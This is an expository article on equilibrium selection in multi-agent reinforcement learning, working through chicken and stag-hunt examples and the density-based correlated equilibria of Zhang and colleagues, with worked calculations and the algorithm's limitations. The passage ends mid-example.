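# Choosing among equilibria by fairness, safety and other non-reward requirements in multi-agent learning

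## Why rewards can leave many equilibria to choose from

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each learns by trial and error from its own numerical reward. In game theory, agents are at an equilibrium if none of them would gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs, and this is the usual test of what the agents have learned. Many games have several equilibria, and some have infinitely many. These equilibria can differ in how much each agent earns, which agent gives way to which, and how often the system passes through a dangerous state. Choosing among them is called equilibrium selection, a term used in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which warns that an equilibrium can be suboptimal for every agent in it.

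A designer may care about such differences for reasons that are not part of any agent's reward. In *Learning Density-Based Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a team of drones with two charging stations. The designer wants the drones to use both stations equally so that no needless queue forms.

### Games, policies and equilibria

The formal setting is the Markov game, a game played over time with a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a probability for each first state. When the agents take a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ in state $s$, a transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r_i(s, a)$ gives the reward of each agent $i$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

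A joint policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ of all combinations of the agents' actions. Because the probabilities attach to combinations, a joint policy can link the agents: two drones can each use either charging station half the time and still never pick the same one. The expected return of agent $i$ is what it can expect to collect, discounted, if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ from then on:

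$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i(s^t, a^t) \,\Big|\, s^0 = s,\ a^0 = a,\ \pi\Big]$$

In a Nash equilibrium the agents choose independently, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, and no agent gains by deviating alone. Write $U_i$ for agent $i$'s expected discounted reward from the start of the game, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. The condition is then

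$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every other policy } \pi_i'.$$

A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. A device draws a joint action from $\pi$ and tells each agent only its own part. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, compare the device to a system administrator who can recommend behaviour but has no power to enforce it. Each agent must therefore find obedience worthwhile, and regret measures whether it does. An agent that hears the recommendation $a_i$ can work out how likely each combination of the others' actions has become. Its regret about an alternative $a_i'$ is what it would expect to gain by switching:

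$$\mathrm{reg}_i(s, a_i, a_i') = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(a_{-i} \mid s, a_i)\,\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i', a_{-i}) - Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big]$$

The joint policy is a correlated equilibrium if this number is zero or negative for every agent, state, recommendation and alternative. The switch lasts one step, since $Q_i^{\pi}$ is calculated with everyone following $\pi$ afterwards. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which an agent's recommendation gives it no information about what the others will do.

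### The crossing game

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can Wait or Go. Game theorists call this situation chicken. The payoffs below (driver 1's first) are the ones Aumann (1987) used for chicken in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*.

| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

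This is a Markov game with one state and one round, so the expected returns are simply the payoffs. Let $p_{WG}$ stand for the probability that driver 1 waits and driver 2 goes, and likewise for the other outcomes. There are four possible pieces of advice, and each yields one linear inequality. (Multiplying the regret by the probability of the advice leaves its sign alone and removes the fractions.)

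| Advice | Obeying pays at least as much as disobeying | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: Wait | $6p_{WW} + 2p_{WG} \ge 7p_{WW} + 0p_{WG}$ | $2p_{WG} \ge p_{WW}$ |
| Driver 1: Go | $7p_{GW} + 0p_{GG} \ge 6p_{GW} + 2p_{GG}$ | $p_{GW} \ge 2p_{GG}$ |
| Driver 2: Wait | $6p_{WW} + 2p_{GW} \ge 7p_{WW} + 0p_{GW}$ | $2p_{GW} \ge p_{WW}$ |
| Driver 2: Go | $7p_{WG} + 0p_{GG} \ge 6p_{WG} + 2p_{GG}$ | $p_{WG} \ge 2p_{GG}$ |

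All four depend on the same threshold. Waiting is worthwhile if the other driver will go with probability at least 1/3, and going is worthwhile if that probability is at most 1/3.

The game has exactly three Nash equilibria. Two are pure, meaning they involve no chance. In each, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, the drivers randomise independently. Each must be indifferent between going and waiting, which happens exactly when the other goes with probability 1/3. Each driver earns $6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 4.67$, and they crash with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{9}$.

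A device that coordinates the drivers, such as a traffic light, can do better. Aumann's example puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except the crash and gives each driver an expected payoff of 5. Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2005), in *Multiagent Learning in Games*, find the highest total payoff with a small linear program, which maximises $12p_{WW} + 9p_{WG} + 9p_{GW}$ subject to the inequalities. The solution gives Wait/Wait probability 1/2 and each one-sided outcome probability 1/4, so each driver's expected payoff is 5.25. This is optimal because adding the two Wait conditions gives $p_{WG} + p_{GW} \ge p_{WW}$, which limits the probability of Wait/Wait to 1/2. The total payoff is 9 for any outcome without a crash, plus 3 more when both wait, so the expected total cannot exceed $9 + 1.5 = 10.5$.

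| Equilibrium | Wait/Wait | Wait/Go | Go/Wait | Go/Go | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 2 always goes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 7 | 9 |
| Driver 1 always goes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 | 9 |
| Independent randomising | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67, 4.67 | 9.33 |
| Highest total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 | 10.5 |
| Most crashes | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 | 7.2 |

The device in the last row makes the drivers collide one time in five, yet neither driver gains by ignoring its advice. As Aumann notes, linear inequalities of this kind define a convex polyhedron, so any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. In the crossing game, the five rows are the corners of that polyhedron, and every other correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of them.

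### What the payoffs leave open

The payoffs don't favour either pure equilibrium overall, because swapping the drivers' names turns one equilibrium into the other without changing the payoff table. Each driver gets a higher reward in a different equilibrium, so a designer can't leave the choice to each driver separately. If each acts out the equilibrium that favours it, both go and both get 0. Having several equilibria can also cause trouble for learning algorithms. In the experiments of *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, agents that computed equilibria as they learned converged consistently in a grid game with one set of equilibrium returns, but sometimes failed to converge in a grid game with three sets.

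Pareto optimality, the condition that no agent can gain without another losing, rules out some equilibria. Among those in the table, it rules out independent randomising, because the highest-total equilibrium gives both drivers a higher reward. But both pure equilibria remain, as do the highest-total equilibrium and every average of it with either pure equilibrium, so there are still infinitely many to choose from.

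Maximising the total selects a single equilibrium, but adding up the drivers' payoffs is a criterion from outside the game. No driver receives the total, and driver 2 earns 1.75 less under the highest-total equilibrium than when it always goes. The choice also depends on the units in which each driver's payoffs are measured, although the set of equilibria does not. If driver 1's payoffs double, both sides of its inequalities double too, so every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. But Go/Wait, in which driver 1 always goes, now has the highest total, $14 + 2 = 16$, compared with $10.5 + 5.25 = 15.75$ for the equilibrium that had the highest total before.

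Stronger assumptions about rationality do not single out one equilibrium either. Aumann proved that if it is common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff given its information, and all start from the same prior beliefs, then their play follows a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium arises from some situation that meets these conditions, so the conditions give no reason to prefer one over another. The value-iteration algorithm that Greenwald and colleagues describe for Markov games leaves this choice to the user, who must supply a rule that selects an equilibrium as well as the game and the discount factor.

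Ashlagi and colleagues measure how much the choice of equilibrium can matter by dividing the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium by the highest total in any Nash equilibrium. For the crossing game, the ratio is $10.5 / 9.33$, or 1.125. They prove that it never exceeds 4/3 in games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs. It has no upper bound if one player has a third action or if there is a third player. This measure compares the best outcomes, but the rewards don't determine whether to compare the best or the worst, a choice they call "a matter of taste".

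### The stag hunt

The drivers at the crossing prefer different pure equilibria. In the stag hunt, both players prefer the same one, but learning can still miss it. Two hunters each choose to track a stag, which takes both of them, or to catch a hare alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example payoffs used here.

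| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare are both Nash equilibria. Stag/Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that gives every agent more than the other equilibria do. Hare/Hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, that means that its action is better for an agent that gives each action of the other even odds: Hare then earns $(3 + 1)/2 = 2$ on average, and Stag $(4 - 10)/2 = -3$. A hunter does better with Stag only if the other hunts stag with probability above 11/12. (The same test is no help at the crossing. Even odds favour Wait, by 4 to 3.5, and Wait/Wait is not an equilibrium.)

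The 11/12 threshold also affects which equilibrium simple learners reach. In policy-gradient learning, each hunter shifts its probability of choosing Stag in whichever direction raises its own expected payoff. It moves towards Stag only while the other hunter's probability of choosing Stag exceeds 11/12, so if both start below the threshold, both end up choosing Hare. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly at random, this happens in $(11/12)^2$ of cases, or 84%, which leaves at most 16% for Stag. Tang and colleagues prove a general form of this bound. They also ran proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, ten times each with losses of 5, 20, 50 and 100 for the lone stag hunter. The hunters rarely ended at Stag/Stag, and they did so less often as the loss increased.

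Other learning rules show the same tendency. Greenwald and colleagues simulated players who respond to a sample of recent play and occasionally make mistakes, in a game where one equilibrium gives each player 5 and the risk-dominant one gives each player 4. The players settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium in all six combinations of memory and sample size. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a cooperative game in which independent learners that never stop exploring reach an equilibrium worth 3 instead of one worth 4, because the former is more robust to a partner's mistakes. According to the paper, a device that biases equilibrium selection would close that gap, but more data or a larger network would not.

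These games are too small to show that learning always favours the safer equilibrium, but they do show that reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee reaching a good one. *DICE* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, includes a proof that if learning repeatedly reaches the worse of two equilibria with some fixed minimum probability, the accumulated loss of welfare can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the agents play an equilibrium in every round. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) therefore first choose a target set of equilibria using an external criterion, such as payoff dominance, and then examine how likely learning is to reach it.

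### Requirements that the rewards leave out

Payoff dominance, risk dominance and total payoff are functions of the agents' rewards. A non-reward requirement is a condition on what happens in the game that is not included in the rewards. Zhang and colleagues distinguish safety (the game never visits certain states), frequency (it visits them a set share of the time) and fairness (it visits two states equally often). All three depend on the state density, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Other requirements concern the order of events.

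A requirement can narrow the set of equilibria considerably without singling out one. At the crossing, a safety requirement could forbid crashes. This would exclude the equilibrium in which the drivers randomise independently, leaving the two pure equilibria, the highest-total one and all averages of these three. If the designer also wants each driver to go first equally often, the remaining equilibria range from a coin flip between the pure ones, worth 4.5 to each driver, to the highest-total one, worth 5.25 to each.

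There are several ways to impose a requirement:

- Density-based selection keeps the game as it is and chooses, among its equilibria, the one with the smallest density error, a number for how far a policy's state density is from the requirement.
- With reward modification the designer changes the payoffs, say by fining both drivers for a crash, so that the wanted behaviour becomes an equilibrium of the changed game, though Zhang and colleagues caution that it may not be an equilibrium of the original.
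- The designer can give agents preferences over the whole pattern of visits, so that the worth of one more visit to a state depends on how often the game visits that state and others.
- A constrained method accepts only policies whose density error or cost stays under a fixed threshold, and too strict a threshold may leave no equilibrium at all.
- Agents with a conservative objective give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, up to planning for the worst case, which can steer them away from danger without a list of forbidden states.
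- For conditions on the order of events, the designer can write the requirement as a logical instruction and reward the agents for carrying it out.

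## Writing a requirement as a measure of visited states

Before a computer can search for a joint policy that avoids crashes or uses two charging stations equally, someone has to turn the requirement into a number that depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues compute this number from how often the game visits each state.

### State density and occupancy measure

The state density of a state $s$ is the expected discounted number of visits to it under a joint policy $\pi$:

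$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s^t = s \mid \pi)$$

The occupancy measure is the same count for pairs of state and joint action:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s^t = s,\ a^t = a \mid \pi)$$

Adding up the occupancy measure over all joint actions in a state gives the density of that state.

A repeated version of the crossing game shows how the two differ. The same drivers now meet round after round, with the payoffs from before and a discount factor of 0.99. The state records which driver last went while the other waited: $s_1$ for driver 1, $s_2$ for driver 2. A coin flip sets the record before the first round. A crash leaves the record as it was, and if both drivers wait, it passes to the other driver. Consider three joint policies:

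- Repeat: the driver on record goes again and the other waits, so the opening coin flip settles who goes for ever.
- Alternate: the driver on record waits and the other goes.
- Flip: a device tosses a fresh coin in every round to decide who goes.

All three are correlated equilibria, because a driver that disobeys loses at least 1 in the current round and never improves its position in later rounds. The occupancy measures of the three equilibria are as follows (Go/Wait means that driver 1 goes).

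| | $s_1$, Go/Wait | $s_1$, Wait/Go | $s_2$, Go/Wait | $s_2$, Wait/Go | Density of $s_1$ | Density of $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alternate | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Flip | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

The occupancy measures tell the policies apart, but the state densities are identical.

### Which tables of numbers are possible

Not every table of non-negative numbers $f(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy. It has to satisfy the Bellman flow constraints, one for each state:

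$$\sum_a f(s,a) = \eta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_a P(s \mid s', a)\, f(s',a)$$

Here $\eta(s)$ is the probability that the game starts in $s$, and $P(s \mid s', a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. The left side counts visits to $s$. The right side counts the ways to get there, by starting in $s$ or by arriving from another visit one step earlier. For $s_1$ under Repeat, the constraint reads $50 = 0.5 + 0.99 \times 50$. These constraints are also sufficient: any non-negative table that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of a policy, and dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers that policy:

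$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{f(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} f(s,a')}$$

The constraints need to hold quite precisely, because a small mismatch recurs at every step and can grow a hundredfold at this discount factor. Suppose that a solver returns a table with 70 for Go/Wait in $s_1$ and 30 for Wait/Go in $s_2$. The two sides of the first constraint are 70 and $0.5 + 0.99 \times 70 = 69.8$, which differ by only 0.2. But the policy recovered from this table is Repeat, whose true densities are 50 and 50, so each density in the table is wrong by 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the largest mismatch alongside their results, and treat the calculated density error as unreliable when the mismatch is large.

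The recovery formula is also undefined for a state the game never visits, because it divides zero by zero. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) allows any choice of actions there. The choice matters more for a correlated equilibrium, because agents must be willing to follow the advice in every state, visited or not. A safety requirement that succeeds completely keeps agents out of some states, so the table contains no information about what they should do there.

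### Why the occupancy measure is convenient

An agent's expected discounted reward is a weighted sum of the entries in the table:

$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$$

Driver 1 gets $50 \times 7 + 50 \times 2 = 450$ under Repeat, and the same total under Alternate and Flip. State densities are also sums of entries, so rewards and visits are both linear in the entries. They are not linear in the policy, because changing the probability of an action in one state changes how often the game reaches all the others.

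The flow constraints are also linear, so the average of two valid tables is valid. Averaging the tables for Repeat and Alternate gives the table for Flip. This works because a joint policy can link the drivers' actions. Under Repeat and Alternate, each driver can follow the record, but Flip puts probability 1/2 on Go/Wait and 1/2 on Wait/Go, which no pair of independent choices can do. Gemp and colleagues, whose players choose independently, give a similar example with two players and two states, in which the midpoint between two feasible points is not feasible. Even with joint policies, the equilibrium conditions are harder to handle than the flow constraints because their expected returns change with the policy.

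### The three density errors

Zhang and colleagues first state each requirement as a condition on a single run of the game. They then replace counts in a run with state densities, which gives an error to minimise. In the table, $S^*$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are sets of states that the designer picks.

| Requirement | Condition on a single run | Density error |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No visits to $S^*$ | $\sum_{s \in S^*} \rho^{\pi}(s)$ |
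| Frequency | Visits to $S^*$ make up a fixed share of the run | $\big\lvert \sum_{s \in S^*} \rho^{\pi}(s) - c \big\rvert$ |
| Fairness | Equally many visits to $S_1$ and to $S_2$ | $\big\lvert \sum_{s \in S_1} \rho^{\pi}(s) - \sum_{s \in S_2} \rho^{\pi}(s) \big\rvert$ |

The densities in a game add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at the discount factor of 0.99 used in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An error of 1 is then one expected discounted visit, or 1% of the total, and a designer who wants the game to spend 10% of its time in $S^*$ would set the target $c$ to 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, the densities add up to only 10, so an error of 1 is 10% of the total. Errors from games with different discount factors are therefore not directly comparable. Gemp and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the densities by $1 - \gamma$, so that they always add up to 1.

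Discounting also makes a visit count for less the later it happens. A visit in the first round counts as 1, but one 69 rounds later counts as about 0.5. The first 300 rounds carry 95% of the total weight, so a target of 10% mostly concerns those rounds, even if the system runs for years. For services that run indefinitely, *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the undiscounted long-run share of time instead. The setting is a single decision-maker, such as a server that runs jobs for several clients. Maximising revenue would give strict priority to the client that pays most. The paper's fairness condition sets a minimum share of time for each state, which a designer can use to guarantee that a low-paying client's backlog is often short. This condition differs from the fairness error above, which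 requires equality between two sets of states, but it is also linear in the occupancy measure when the dynamics are known.

### Expected visits and visits in a single run

Repeat, Alternate and Flip all have a fairness error of 0, because each has density 50 in both states. Under Repeat, though, the same driver goes in every round of a run. The gap between the two states is therefore 100 in every run, and the expected gap is zero only because driver 1 goes in half of the runs and driver 2 in the other half.

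| Joint policy | Density error | Typical gap in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0 | 100 |
| Repeat, if the record switches by accident in 1% of rounds | 0 | 57.6 |
| Flip | 0 | 7.1 |
| Alternate | 0 | 0.5 |

(The typical gap is the root mean square, over runs, of the difference in discounted visits to the two states. Alternate does not reach zero because the first round has slightly more weight than the second.)

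What matters is whether one averages before or after calculating the error. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this difference for a single agent. Let $d$ be the visit counts in one run and $F$ the error as a function of those counts. If $F$ is convex, as all three density errors are, Jensen's inequality gives

$$F(\mathbb{E}[d]) \le \mathbb{E}[F(d)]$$

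Under Repeat the left side is 0 and the right side is 100. The two sides are always equal if $F$ is linear, so the problem doesn't arise for ordinary rewards. It doesn't arise for the safety error either. With frequency and fairness errors, which contain an absolute value, a policy that is perfect on average can be bad in every run.

Mutti and colleagues also tested how much this matters. One of their tasks amounts to a frequency requirement that the agent spend a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another, in runs of 12 steps. The policy that was optimal for single runs matched the target exactly, while the one that was optimal for expected visits had a positive probability of missing it. The examples were deliberately tiny, so they show that the loss can occur but not how large it usually is.

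Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a single run need not visit states in the expected shares, however long it lasts. Their counterexample has the same structure as Repeat, with one random choice that sends the process to one of two states for good. They also prove that a single run does give the expected shares if visits are measured as undiscounted long-run averages and if, under every policy, the process eventually settles into the same set of states whatever happens early on. Ghalme and colleagues assume a stronger version of this condition, so the minimum shares in their model hold over the long term in each run as well as on average.

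With discounting, the gap can remain even then. Santos and colleagues added a small chance of jumping to any state in their experiments, which removed the difference for long-run averages but not for discounted visits. The accidental switches in the table above have a similar effect. They guarantee that each driver eventually gets its turn, but one driver can keep going for about a hundred rounds first, and those rounds carry most of the discounted weight.

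Averaging over 100 separate pairs of drivers who follow Repeat reduces the typical gap from 100 to 10. Expected density may therefore be a reasonable measure for a designer who only cares about totals across a fleet. It is much less suitable if the same two agents stay together and each cares about its own treatment.

Minimising the error in single runs is difficult because the best action can then depend on what has already happened. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that a policy based only on the current state can be strictly worse than one that also uses past visits. Alternate works without extra memory only because the state records who went last. A running discounted count of visits is enough memory, but the number of possible counts grows very quickly with the length of the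 run. The paper also proves that deciding whether any policy reaches a given score is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Approximate planning can still do better than optimizing expected visits. The same paper tests this on tasks where the agent should match a target pattern of visits, using a planner that searches ahead from the current visit count. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the planner's average squared distance from the target was 0.02, versus 0.05 for the policy that is optimal in expectation. In Taxi, another standard test environment, both scored 0.05. The planner needs a simulator of the environment, and the tasks involve a single agent, so there are no equilibrium conditions to satisfy.

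Even a single run that ends with equal totals can be unfair along the way. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends each country 10,000 doses a month. The other sends country A 20,000 a month for two months, then does the same for country B. The totals are equal, but under the second plan country B waits two months for its first dose. Discounting barely reflects this delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, the gap between the countries is about 1% of the total. Alamdari and colleagues therefore let the designer assess fairness at chosen times, such as every month, and score each run before averaging over runs. This again requires memory. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older events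 gradually fade, so that its size stays bounded however long the process runs. Requirements that events happen in a particular order need a different kind of memory, which tracks the steps already completed.

### A small density is not a guarantee

For safety, the move from single runs to expectations is harmless in one case. Visits can't be negative, so if the density of the bad states is exactly zero, the probability of ever visiting one is zero too. Above zero there is no such guarantee. At a discount factor of 0.99, all of these give a safety error of about 1:

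- The game is certain to visit a bad state in the first round, and never does so again.
- It visits a bad state in 1% of rounds, for ever.
- It has a 1% chance of starting in a bad state and staying there.
- It is certain to enter a bad state after 458 rounds and never leave.

Most designers would not regard these as equally safe. A density does limit the near-term risk. Each visit up to round $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so the probability of a visit by then is at most the density divided by $\gamma^T$. For a density of 0.01, the risk over the first 100 rounds is at most 2.7%. Over 500 rounds the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information. A designer who needs a firm guarantee can require zero density, if any equilibrium achieves it, or impose a condition that every run must meet with probability one. Santos and colleagues (2024) trace the second kind of condition, for long-run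 average costs, to work by Ross and Varadarajan in the 1980s.

### Equal visits and equal payoffs

The fairness error compares states, so it measures fairness between agents only if the designer chooses states that reflect how each agent fares. Two charging stations can be in use equally often while one drone never charges. To rule this out, the designer would have to use states that record which drone is charging, and compare those instead of the stations.

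Equal turns need not mean equal rewards either. If driver 1's payoffs double, as in the earlier example, the drivers still go equally often under Alternate, but driver 1 collects 900 and driver 2 only 450. A device that decides only who goes would have to let driver 1 go in one round out of five to equalise their payoffs, at 6 each per round. Whether that is fairer depends on whether driver 1 really gains twice as much or only the units have changed. Counting visits avoids this question but ignores any real difference in what a turn is worth to each driver.

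## Choosing the equilibrium with the best state density

Zhang and colleagues put the equilibrium condition and the density error into one optimisation problem. A density-based correlated equilibrium is a joint policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \varphi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{reg}_i(s, a_i, a_i') \le 0 \ \text{ for all } i, s, a_i, a_i'$$

where $\varphi(\pi)$ is the density error. Each of the three density errors gives a variant of the concept:

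- A minimum density correlated equilibrium has the fewest expected visits to the states the designer wants to avoid (safety).
- A frequency matching correlated equilibrium comes closest to a target number of visits (frequency).
- A minimum density gap correlated equilibrium has the smallest difference in visits between two sets of states (fairness).

The definition allows any real-valued function of the chosen densities, so a designer with several requirements can also add their errors together, with weights if some matter more than others.

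The requirement appears only in the objective, and the constraints are those of the original game. The designer therefore always gets an answer, even if the requirement is unrealistic, because some equilibrium always comes closest to meeting it. But that equilibrium may still be far from the requirement, and the definition doesn't limit the error.

### The crossing game by hand

The density error depends on how often the game visits each state, but the one-round crossing game has only one state. We can therefore give each of the four outcomes its own state, which the game enters after the drivers move and then leaves for good. The density of each new state is $\gamma$ times the probability of its outcome, and the calculation can ignore $\gamma$ because it is the same for all four. The new states have no rewards, so the correlated equilibria are still the ones that satisfy the four inequalities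 for Wait and Go.

The safest equilibria minimise the crash probability $p_{GG}$. The minimum is 0, and the equilibria that reach it form a triangle whose corners are the two pure equilibria and the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Payoffs across the triangle range from (7, 2) to (2, 7). Many linear-programming solvers return a corner, and at each of the two pure equilibria one driver always waits.

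Adding the fairness error $|p_{GW} - p_{WG}|$ reduces the triangle to a line from the coin flip between the pure equilibria to the highest-total equilibrium.

A frequency requirement can narrow the choice to a single equilibrium. Suppose the designer requires only that Wait/Wait occur half the time. Since $p_{WW}$ can't exceed $p_{WG} + p_{GW}$ in equilibrium, it can reach 1/2 only if there are no crashes and the one-sided outcomes together make up the other half. Each one-sided outcome also needs a probability of at least 1/4, so both have exactly 1/4. This leaves only the highest-total equilibrium, which has no crashes and treats the drivers equally, although the designer required neither.

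This works because no equilibrium allows more than 1/2. Many equilibria meet a target of 1/3, including one in which the drivers crash with probability 2/15. No equilibrium meets a target of 0.7, so the selection again returns the highest-total equilibrium, this time with an error of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one density objective may leave several equilibria and suggest further selection among them as future work.

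### The algorithm

In a one-round game the payoffs are fixed, and a single linear program is enough. In a longer game, the expected returns $Q_i^{\pi}$ in the regret depend on the policy that the designer is trying to find. Zhang and colleagues first rewrite the problem in terms of a table $f(s,a)$ that satisfies the flow constraints and is therefore an occupancy measure. The regret condition becomes

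$$\sum_{a_{-i}} f(s, a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[Q_i(s, a_i', a_{-i}) - Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le 0.$$

The left side is the original regret multiplied by the expected discounted number of times that agent $i$ receives the recommendation $a_i$ in state $s$. Multiplying by a positive number leaves the sign unchanged.

The condition is still not linear, because it multiplies the unknown $f$ by $Q_i$, which depends on $f$. If the action values $Q_i$ are held fixed, each bracket is a known number and the left side is a weighted sum of the entries of $f$. The flow constraints and the safety error are already linear. The other two errors contain an absolute value $|X|$. The standard way to remove it is to minimise a new variable $z$ subject to $z \ge X$ and $z \ge -X$. The result is a linear program. For the repeated crossing game with its two record states, the program has eight unknown entries of $f$,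 eight regret conditions and two flow constraints.

Density-based correlated policy iteration, the algorithm in the paper, alternates between this program and an update of the action values:

1. Start with a guess for every agent's action values $Q_i(s,a)$.
2. Hold the values fixed and solve the linear program for $f$.
3. Read off the joint policy by dividing each entry of $f$ by the total for its state.
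4. Re-estimate the values under this policy from sampled moves. When joint action $a$ in state $s$ has led to state $s'$ and reward $r_i$, compute $V_i(s') = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_i(s',a')$ and set $Q_i(s,a)$ to $(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,(r_i + \gamma V_i(s'))$. The learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks as sampling continues.
5. Return to step 2 with the new values. After a set number of rounds (250 in the paper's experiments), output the policy and its density error.

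If step 4 reproduces the values that step 2 used, no agent has positive weighted regret under the policy's own values. The policy then meets the equilibrium condition in every state the game visits.

The method can miss regret in states that the policy never visits. Suppose that the two hunters from the stag hunt start at home. Hunter 1 decides whether both stay there, for 2 each, or go to the forest for one round of the stag hunt, after which the game ends. The designer wants them to avoid the forest. If they stay at home, every entry of $f$ for the forest is zero, so every weighted regret there is zero, whatever the policy recommends. Suppose the program gives all four combinations of Stag and Hare equal probability in the forest. A trip there is then worth about −0.5 to each hunter, so hunter 1 stays at home and the output shows no regret. But a hunter told "Stag" in the forest would gain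 5 by switching to Hare, so the policy fails the definition of a correlated equilibrium, which covers every state. One solution is to calculate a separate correlated equilibrium for each unvisited state, using the current action values as payoffs.

### A stable result need not have the smallest error

Fixing the action values makes the problem linear, but it can also exclude the equilibrium that the designer is looking for. In the repeated crossing game, suppose the designer wants a density of 30 in $s_1$, the state in which driver 1 is on record. A device that lets driver 1 go with probability 0.298 in every round, and driver 2 otherwise, meets this target exactly. It is also a correlated equilibrium. Now start the algorithm with the action values of Repeat, the equilibrium in which the driver on record always goes again. In $s_1$, where Wait/Wait passes the record to driver 2 and a crash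 leaves it with driver 1, those values are:

| Outcome in $s_1$ | Value to driver 1 | Value to driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait/Wait | 204 | 699 |
| Wait/Go | 200 | 700 |
| Go/Wait | 700 | 200 |
| Go/Go | 693 | 198 |

Driver 1 is better off going whatever driver 2 does, because giving up the record would mean waiting forever. Driver 2 then does better by waiting (200) than by crashing (198). Only Go/Wait satisfies the regret conditions in $s_1$, and by symmetry only Wait/Go does in $s_2$. The linear program thus has a single feasible solution, again Repeat, so the density error has no influence on the outcome. Repeat's density in $s_1$ is 50, an error of 20, and re-estimating the values does not change the result.

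The result is an equilibrium, but not a density-based one, since another equilibrium has an error of 0. Running the algorithm from several initial guesses and keeping the best equilibrium would help but would not guarantee success. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments, runs on the same task often ended with quite different errors. Dependence on the initial guess could explain this, but Zhang and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

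In other games the algorithm may never converge. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman construct a game with two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Only player 1 can act in state 1, and only player 2 can act in state 2. The acting player can keep the turn or send it to the other player. In state 1, keeping the turn gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 a reward of 0, while sending it gives player 1 0 and player 2 3. In state 2, keeping the turn gives player 1 a reward of 3 and player 2 a reward of 1, while sending it gives both players 0.

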